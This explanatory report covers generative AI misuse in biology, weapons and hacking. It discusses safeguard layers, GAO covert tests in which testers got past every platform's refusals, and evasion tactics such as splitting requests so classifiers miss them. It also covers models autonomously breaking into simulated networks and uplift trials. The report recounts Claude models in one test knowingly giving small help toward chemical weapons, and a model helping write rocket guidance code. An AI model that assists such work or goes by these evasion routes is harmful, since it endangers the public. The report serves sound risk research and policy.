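# Misuse of generative AI in sensitive domains, and why it is hard to explain, test and govern

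## What misuse in a sensitive domain means, and how it is normally prevented

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video, computer code or biological sequences in response to a request. Most people use it for ordinary work and study, but some use it to defraud, harass or attack others. In certain fields, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens or sexual imagery of real people, a single output can cause serious harm. Developers try to prevent such misuse with several layers of protection, from choosing the training data to limiting who has access. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers, says of the available methods that "none are wholly reliable". It is also hard to judge how well these methods work, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's internals why it gave a particular answer, and outsiders often cannot repeat a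 developer's safety tests.

### How a model turns a request into an output

A generative model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers feed the model an enormous collection of text or images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts part of it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, divides this training into two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training shapes its behaviour, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

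When someone types a request, a language model turns the words into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The final output is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Each pick is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Many image generators instead start from random visual noise and remove a little of it at each step, moving towards a picture that fits the request.

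Neither process uses a written list of permitted outputs. When a language model declines a request, it produces the refusal through the same word-by-word calculation as any other reply.

### Misuse, error and sensitive domains

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, whereas an error is a system failure in which nobody meant harm. In a case that Bengio and colleagues use to show how hard medical answers are to check, a doctor asks whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Her heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, which warfarin helps prevent, but her kidney disease and falls could lead to internal bleeding. A reply that recommended warfarin without mentioning the bleeding risk would be an error. Using the same system to forge a hospital report about her for an insurance claim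 would be misuse, even if every medical detail were right. A more accurate system makes fewer medical errors but also produces better forgeries.

A domain is sensitive when one harmful output can do serious injury. Sensitivity also depends on whether the injury can be undone. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release or be sure of deleting every copy of an image. It also matters whether the output is harmful in itself or only a means to harm. A sexual image of a child is harmful as soon as it exists, and Bengio and colleagues note that it remains harmful even when viewers know a machine made it. Laboratory advice harms nobody until a person with materials, skill and a motive acts on it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in a draft guide to managing misuse that the risk depends partly on the motives, resources and constraints of the people involved, as well as on the model.

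This difference affects what an investigator can learn from an output. An abusive image is itself the harm, but an investigator who finds a page of laboratory advice still has to estimate its uplift, meaning how much better people do at the task with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The same page may also be useful to legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the AI developer about one of its Claude models, gives two examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

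A model can contribute to a harmful act in three ways. It can answer questions, for example about a pathogen or a software flaw. It can fabricate content, such as a cloned voice or a false document. Or it can carry out the act as an agent, which is a model that someone has connected to tools like a web browser and given a goal. Someone who gets answers still has to carry out the act, while someone with a fabricated video only has to show it to the victim, and someone with an agent may have to do little more than give the instruction. One scheme can combine these uses. For example, Bengio and colleagues reproduce a deceptive email that a model wrote using a profile of its target that AI had also compiled.

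### What people have used these systems for

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of misuse in practice from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, draws on 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. It sorts the tactics into two families. People either exploit what a system can already do or attack the system itself, for instance by corrupting its training data or by jailbreaking it (getting round its restrictions).

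In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited ordinary capabilities, and most cases required little technical skill. Impersonation was the most common tactic, usually with cloned voices or video. In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters who had used AI to pose as several colleagues on a video call. Attempts to shape public opinion made up about 27 per cent of the total, money-making from products and services 21 per cent, scams and fraud 18 per cent, and harassment about 6 per cent. Almost all the attacks on AI systems were demonstrations by researchers. The team found only two others, one of which was a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures as training material.

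Marchal and colleagues used a wider definition of misuse than the one above. It covers attacks on AI systems and any deliberate use that "may cause downstream harm", so their cases include a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website that carried flattering news stories written by AI. The cases come from news reports, and journalists can spot an AI imitation of a celebrity more easily than a covert break-in. Cyberattacks make up 1.2 per cent of the cases, but this is only weak evidence that they were rare, and it does not show how much harm they did.

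Bengio and colleagues, who cover evidence published before December 2025, describe four areas of malicious use, and the evidence varies considerably between them. Individual cases of fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI are well documented, but nobody has systematic figures for how common they are. Laboratory studies show that AI-written content can change people's beliefs, and its use for manipulation outside the laboratory is documented but not yet widespread. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers use AI in cyber operations, though it is uncertain whether this has increased the overall scale of attacks. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

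In August 2026 Anthropic went beyond that last position, writing that its own assessments show Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology. A developer that reports finding a danger has to rely much more heavily on its safeguards than one that cannot rule the danger out.

### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, surveys the safeguards that developers use against the most extreme cases, in which people outside governments carry out cyberattacks or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It groups these safeguards into three levels. Developers change the model by filtering its pre-training data and by post-training. They control the service through which people reach the model by monitoring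 use and limiting access. They also test the model before release, and the results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards.

The earliest safeguard is **filtering the training data**. A model trained without virology papers should be less able to help with a virus, and an image generator trained without nudity should be worse at producing it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering works better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour. It is difficult because training datasets are huge and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context. Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers.

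In **refusal training**, which is part of post-training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. xAI calls this its "most basic safeguard" against malicious use in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Developers strengthen it by collecting attacks that succeeded and training the model to withstand them. One public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues. But developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, which gives attackers who find a new method a head start.

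**Input and output filters** are separate, smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. In Claude Fable 5, for example, when a classifier detects a biology request that it covers, the software sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answers instead. At launch, Anthropic deliberately made the filter so broad that it caught almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms or laboratory results. The company reasoned that this would let it release the model for other purposes without waiting for a more precise filter.

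In the following weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent, and most of that drop should come from fewer false alarms. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. The figure does not measure how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic gives no miss rate and says only that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research content.

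**Account monitoring** looks for patterns across a user's activity. A user can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, and a filter that checks one message at a time may pass them all. A developer that sees the whole history is more likely to notice and can close the account. Bengio and colleagues caution that some misuse is still hard to detect, and that enforcement can also catch safety researchers whose work resembles an attack.

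**Restricted access** sets safeguards according to who is asking rather than what they ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes two configurations of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Life scientists can also get more permissive settings through the company's verification programme. Restricted access is the only layer that can help the vaccine researcher without also helping a stranger who types the same words, and it depends on sound vetting.

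Developers stack these layers, a strategy called defence-in-depth, because each layer sometimes fails. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the failures are likely to be related, because a request that passes convincingly for ordinary research may get past the refusal training, the filter and the person reviewing the account for the same reason. The share that gets past all three is then somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten.

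Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, also have far fewer safeguards. Filters, account monitoring and access limits work because the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Once people run their own copies, only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and users can remove refusals with further training. Bengio and colleagues see some promise in filtering training data, because it makes a model harder to tamper with in this way.

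### Explaining a result and obtaining it again

Every decision about these layers depends on tests, and four terms describe what can make a test result trustworthy. In an invented example that illustrates all four, a developer's staff write 200 dangerous questions about a pathogen, ask a model each one once, and count 190 refusals, or 95 per cent.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict what it does. Here, researchers would use the model's activations to find out what distinguished the ten questions it answered from the 190 it refused. Perhaps the refusals depended more on an alarming tone than on the content. Researchers might look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. Asking the model for its reasons is no substitute, because the reply is just more generated text.

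Repeatability means that the same staff get the same result when they run the same 200 questions on the same model again. Reproducibility means that other people get the same result using the developer's questions, scoring rules and version of the model. Replication is a new study of the same question, such as an outside laboratory writing 200 pathogen questions of its own to see whether the model still refuses about 95 per cent. ACM, the main society of computer scientists, defines these terms in much the same way in *Artifact Review and Badging*, its scheme for labelling papers whose results others have checked. ACM swapped its meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older papers may use them the other way round.

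A risk assessor needs repeatability to tell a real change from noise. If every question has the same 5 per cent chance of being answered, the number of refusals will typically vary by about three from one run to the next, and occasionally by six, through chance. A new safeguard that raises the number from 190 to 193 may therefore have had no effect. Reproducibility protects against the developer's mistakes and against bias from its interest in a good score. Replication shows whether the 95 per cent describes the model or only those 200 questions, which the developer may have used, knowingly or not, to train it. Interpretability matters because attackers will try requests that no tester thought of, and an assessor who knew why the model refuses could judge how it might respond to those too.

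## How models can give dangerous technical help

An attacker who uses a pathogen, a poison, a bomb or a computer intrusion has to find information, make a plan, solve practical problems, sometimes design something new, and then act. Language models can help with all of this, though not equally. In biology, chemistry and explosives, a person still has to obtain and handle the materials. Hacking happens almost entirely on computers, so a model with the right tools can do much of the work itself.

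### Finding information

Much of the knowledge behind existing weapons is already published, scattered across textbooks, research papers and old government documents. A search engine returns pages that a beginner may not understand, while a language model answers the user's specific question, explains the terms and takes follow-up questions. The model therefore helps most when the user does not know what to look for. But a user who could not have found the answer alone usually cannot tell whether a fluent answer is correct.

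Developers try to define how much such help is too much. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain previously developed weapons of these types and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, yet called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". Both can be true because the risk depends on more than what the model can do.

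### Planning, and the GAO's covert tests

A plan organizes information about what to use, where and when to use it, and what to get first. Some attackers already use chatbots to make such plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

The best public evidence of how much dangerous help the main commercial systems will give comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests it ran in spring 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked for a review of malicious uses of AI. GAO tested the four most used platforms as of April 2026, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to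 cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each platform a letter and one scenario, with the bomb going to platforms A and B and the grid attack to C and D. The report gives each platform's results only by letter, so readers can't tell which company runs it.

All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every time, the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's staff got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO said the information was not new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

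GAO's staff checked whether the plans were viable by doing research, carrying out surveillance and interviewing experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. Experts also helped them decide which parts of the plans they could safely validate. Calling a plan "viable" was therefore partly an informed judgement. GAO could not test the plans by carrying out an attack, and someone who tries to follow a plan that convinced an expert may still fail.

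The four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok) told GAO that they continually test their systems, keep expanding their safeguards and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. ABC News reports that all four also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. That may well be true, but the tests were done in the spring, too early to confirm it.

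GAO's tests show that persistent testers could get a viable attack plan out of each of the four most used platforms. GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform, so the tests do not give a failure rate. If every platform had a 50 per cent chance of producing such a plan, GAO would have succeeded on all four about 6 per cent of the time. If the chance were 80 per cent, it would have done so about 41 per cent of the time. Four successes therefore make a low rate unlikely, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of 80 per cent from one of 100 per cent. Each success also took hours of deliberate effort, so the tests do not measure what share of single harmful requests a platform refuses.

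These results also cannot be used to rank the platforms. The platforms are identified only by letter, and even if they were named, A and C could not be compared because they had different tasks. All four runs used AI, so the contrast with "weeks or months" is an estimate. Measuring uplift would require a second group doing the same work without AI.

Someone with a plan still has to obtain materials, which sellers may restrict or report, and prepare without anyone noticing. Planning help can also make it easier to go unnoticed. GAO judged that at least one platform had given enough information to help an attacker avoid detection.

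### Solving practical problems

Physical work often fails in ways that written instructions do not cover. When a culture dies or a part does not fit, an experienced worker recognises the cause from having seen it before. Researchers call this ability tacit knowledge. A model can suggest causes if the user describes the failure well, but a novice may not notice the detail that matters, and advice cannot replace hands-on practice.

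Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse the company had found since December 2025, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of the model at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group hid its aims by splitting the work so that no single session revealed them. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

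In all four of the report's cases of weapons development, including the Yemeni group's, the people involved already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude gave them real uplift by saving them skilled labour, but these cases provide little evidence about whether a model could turn someone without the hardware or that knowledge into a weapons engineer.

Models can also give only slight help. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a highly dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The company's biology filters limited this work to two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The research group probably already had samples of the virus, which few would-be attackers have.

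### Designing something new

The cases so far mostly concern known weapons and familiar kinds of research. Designing a new molecule is different work and often involves a different kind of model. A biological design model learns from biological data, such as the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and proposes new sequences, whereas a chatbot works mainly with text. A scientist might specify that a protein should attach to a certain target, and the model returns candidates. It does not teach the user how to make them, so it is most useful to people who already know how to judge and test them.

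Refusals also suit chatbots better than design models, because a question in ordinary language often gives some clue to its purpose. A request to a design model may consist only of sequences and numerical targets, which can look the same whether the user wants a medicine or a poison. Developers of design models therefore have to rely more on filtering the training data and restricting access.

The two kinds of model can be used together, because a chatbot can write the software for a design project. One researcher described in Anthropic's report used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venom components, and then to build a generative system to optimise their properties. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other treatments, but the catalogue also covered targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher used Claude to help redesign toxins computationally for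 a national research programme, and told it to describe some of the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through, as the company had intended. It built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas this work involved new compounds that could become either drugs or toxic agents. Since a filter cannot reliably identify what a technical user intends, Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

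A proposed sequence is only a prediction. To do harm with it, someone has to make the molecule, test whether it works as predicted, and produce and deliver enough of it. A state programme with laboratories and staff is much better placed to do this than a lone attacker, so it makes little sense to speak of a single biological risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, which it treats as one narrow pathway. Anthrax and misuse by states need separate analysis because the obstacles are different.

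### Acting through tools

An agent can take steps as well as recommend them, which for physical weapons mainly affects procurement. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude with automated browsing to find suppliers and draft enquiries for goods with both civilian and military uses. Some of the paperwork described routing goods through third countries to evade European export controls. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane on its own.

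Safeguards may also work less well when a model is operating a computer than when it is answering questions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used a graphical interface. According to the news site SOFX, both models were more open to misuse in that setting, with instances of "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". Such small help is far less than someone would need to make a usable weapon.

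Hacking requires no laboratory or manual skill. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic describes, AI carried out or directed the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. In another operation, an attacker went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

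These attackers still directed their models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured what a model can do alone. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

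EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Three conditions limit what this test shows. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measures the models' ability, not what the public could get from the released product. A setup error gave the model a head start, and without it the run might have failed or might only have taken longer. Finally, no security team was watching the network.

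The lack of defenders is probably the most important of the three. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short separate tasks. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion, or avoiding detection. So GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two successful models, had barely improved at evasion, the skill Zero Energy was least suited to test because it had no defenders. However, an attack that takes five hours leaves defenders little time to respond, even if they notice it.

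Irregular judged that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The meaning of "hardened" matters because OpenAI's own framework also uses the term. Under that framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said after preliminary tests that it could not rule this level out for Astra. Zero Energy is evidence for the second condition if its controls count as hardened, but it is weaker evidence for the first, which concerns real-world systems, because its network is simulated.

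*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, while that question was still open, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The institute had consulted the Centre while building its harder networks.

### What outsiders can check in company reports

All the espionage, weapons and biology cases above come from Anthropic's account of its own customers. News headlines said Anthropic had "blocked" this misuse, a word that fits some cases better than others. Anthropic itself says it "disrupted" the activity, which generally means it banned the accounts after finding them, often when Claude had already done a good deal of work.

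The clearest block was in May 2026, when a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude later helped edit written outputs of the same research. When one company's model refuses a request, users may therefore just take it to another company's model.

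A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier blocked nothing at the time because the application focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

These scientists evaded Anthropic's access rules and did research with possible dangerous uses, but the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

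How much an outsider can verify depends on the field. For a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published web addresses and other technical traces that companies can look for in their own records. Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026. The biology cases offer almost no such evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers and institutions, their countries and the specific agents, partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. The company also says that naming scientists could expose them to harm. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the public must take the facts, the interpretation and the estimates of uplift on trust. Governments and other AI companies that received Anthropic's intelligence may be able to check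 more.

Anthropic also presents these cases as its most notable and novel finds and says they are not typical, so they cannot show how common misuse is or how much goes unnoticed. The company has a commercial interest in how it appears, too. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

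David Stiefel, a biosecurity director, takes a more favourable view in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. Stiefel praises Anthropic for "showing its work" and sees clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The hacking cases support that conclusion well, but for biology it goes further than Anthropic's own wording. Stiefel is also encouraged that the company disrupted each case, although one operator returned within days.

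### How a first major attack might happen

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has already occurred and work back to its causes. They examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute. In their account, choices made throughout a model's life, and not only the attacker's actions, help determine whether the attack is possible. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports the paper's warning that firms must act now.

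The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Casper and colleagues meant the predictions to be falsifiable, which makes them more useful than a general warning. But they are hard to assess until an attack happens, and several years without one would not refute them or show that the danger was small.

Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects a slower change, in which AI lowers the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning but also gives counterterrorism agencies better tools. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. Juelich, a co-author of the Belfer paper, writes with more urgency, but an armed group adopting AI for its existing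 work is also roughly what Subrahmanian would expect.

Some skeptics go further and argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. They say most would-be attackers fail because they cannot get materials, lack manual skill or attract attention, and that a chatbot changes none of this. They usually cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts at biological attack failed even though it had money and trained scientists. Yet the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, so practical barriers do not protect equally against every weapon.

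Practical barriers protect least in hacking, where after Zero Energy the main barriers left are safeguards and alert defenders. They are also low for attacks with ordinary firearms. Doubts that model advice adds much danger are most persuasive in biology, but even there they depend on why people fail. Better advice will change little if novices cannot obtain a pathogen, but patient, expert help at any time could change a great deal if they fail because they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong. Trials with human participants can help show which is the case.

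## Measuring whether AI help makes a novice more dangerous

To measure uplift, researchers give a chatbot to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Without the second group, they couldn't tell how many of the successful AI users would have succeeded anyway with a search engine and enough time.

### Uplift and marginal risk

The usual measure is the risk ratio, a term from medicine, where the outcome is typically an illness. In these trials the outcome is success at the task:

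risk ratio = (share of the AI group that succeeds) ÷ (share of the comparison group that succeeds)

If 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 without it, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the AI group did worse.

The ratio alone doesn't show how much danger AI adds. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success adds one success per million attempts, while doubling a one-in-ten chance adds 100,000. Policymakers mostly want to know the marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Roughly:

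marginal risk = (attempts with AI × chance of success with AI − attempts without AI × chance of success without AI) × harm per success

A trial can estimate only how likely novices are to succeed with and without AI help, and it has to use a safe stand-in for the real task. It can't show whether chatbots lead more people to try, or how much harm a successful attempt would do.

The answer also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic compares its models with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. By late 2026 the alternatives also include older chatbots, some of them open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. But comparing a new model only with its predecessor can hide a trend. If four successive models each multiply the success rate by 1.3, each increase looks modest, but together they almost triple the rate.

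The word "uplift" has no agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for running such trials, lists conflicting uses. RAND, a US research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute applies it to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to one model's improvement over another, with no human participants.

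Early trials in this field were small and took place on paper. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

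### The laboratory trial

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research nonprofit Active Site gives a plain-language account of a much larger trial it ran in a working laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone, without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

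An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

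The core tasks, three of the trial's five, were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI |
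|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team had specified in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79.

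That figure suggests AI users did about a fifth worse, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut success to about a quarter of its level without AI, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With two more successes in the AI group, the ratio would have been 1.18.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. The model estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. It gave an 85.5 per cent chance that the true effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than a result specified in advance, because the team turned to the pooled analysis after seeing how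 uninformative the main comparison was.

Partial progress favoured AI more consistently. The team split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a modest early advantage is counted repeatedly. In cell culture, the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such a head start into a finished product, though the trial can't show whether that would happen.

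### What so small a trial could detect

If AI really doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the AI group would average about ten successes and the group without AI about five. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that the AI group would get at least so large a share of the successes by chance alone, and they required that probability to be below 5 per cent. If five people succeed without AI, the AI group needs at least 13 successes to meet this threshold, since the probability is 6.4 per cent with 12 successes and 4.1 per cent with 13.

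So a group that averages ten successes has to reach 13, which it would do only about 21 per cent of the time. The number of successes without AI also varies, and when it is low, the AI group needs fewer. Across every combination of results, a trial of this size had about a 29 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling. Hong and colleagues give about 36 per cent for a slightly different case, a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures). On either figure, the trial would probably have missed such an effect.

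The test was weaker than the researchers had planned. They expected 18.8 per cent of people to finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that gap. But the work proved much harder than they had expected from their pilots. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, they would have needed roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.

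The result nevertheless surprised many experts. In a companion survey, specialists and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The ratio of those forecasts, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval, so the trial did not disprove the relative uplift that experts expected. It did contradict the absolute success rates they predicted, because very few novices completed all three tasks in eight weeks, with or without a chatbot.

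### The study on computers

The other large 2026 study points in the opposite direction. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds worked on the written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI.

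With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracy rates. The effect is still large, and too large by far to put down to chance.

On a test of practical virology problems, average scores were 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, and on a similar test about human pathogens they were 0.104 and 0.413. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem, on which the group without AI scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that problem. An omission in the instructions makes this result harder to interpret, but it fits the idea that AI helps most when the user hasn't yet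 found the right source.

In the study, AI-assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Of the participants with AI, 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a count of harmful requests that the models answered.

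### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is physical skill, the hands-on part of tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the movements.

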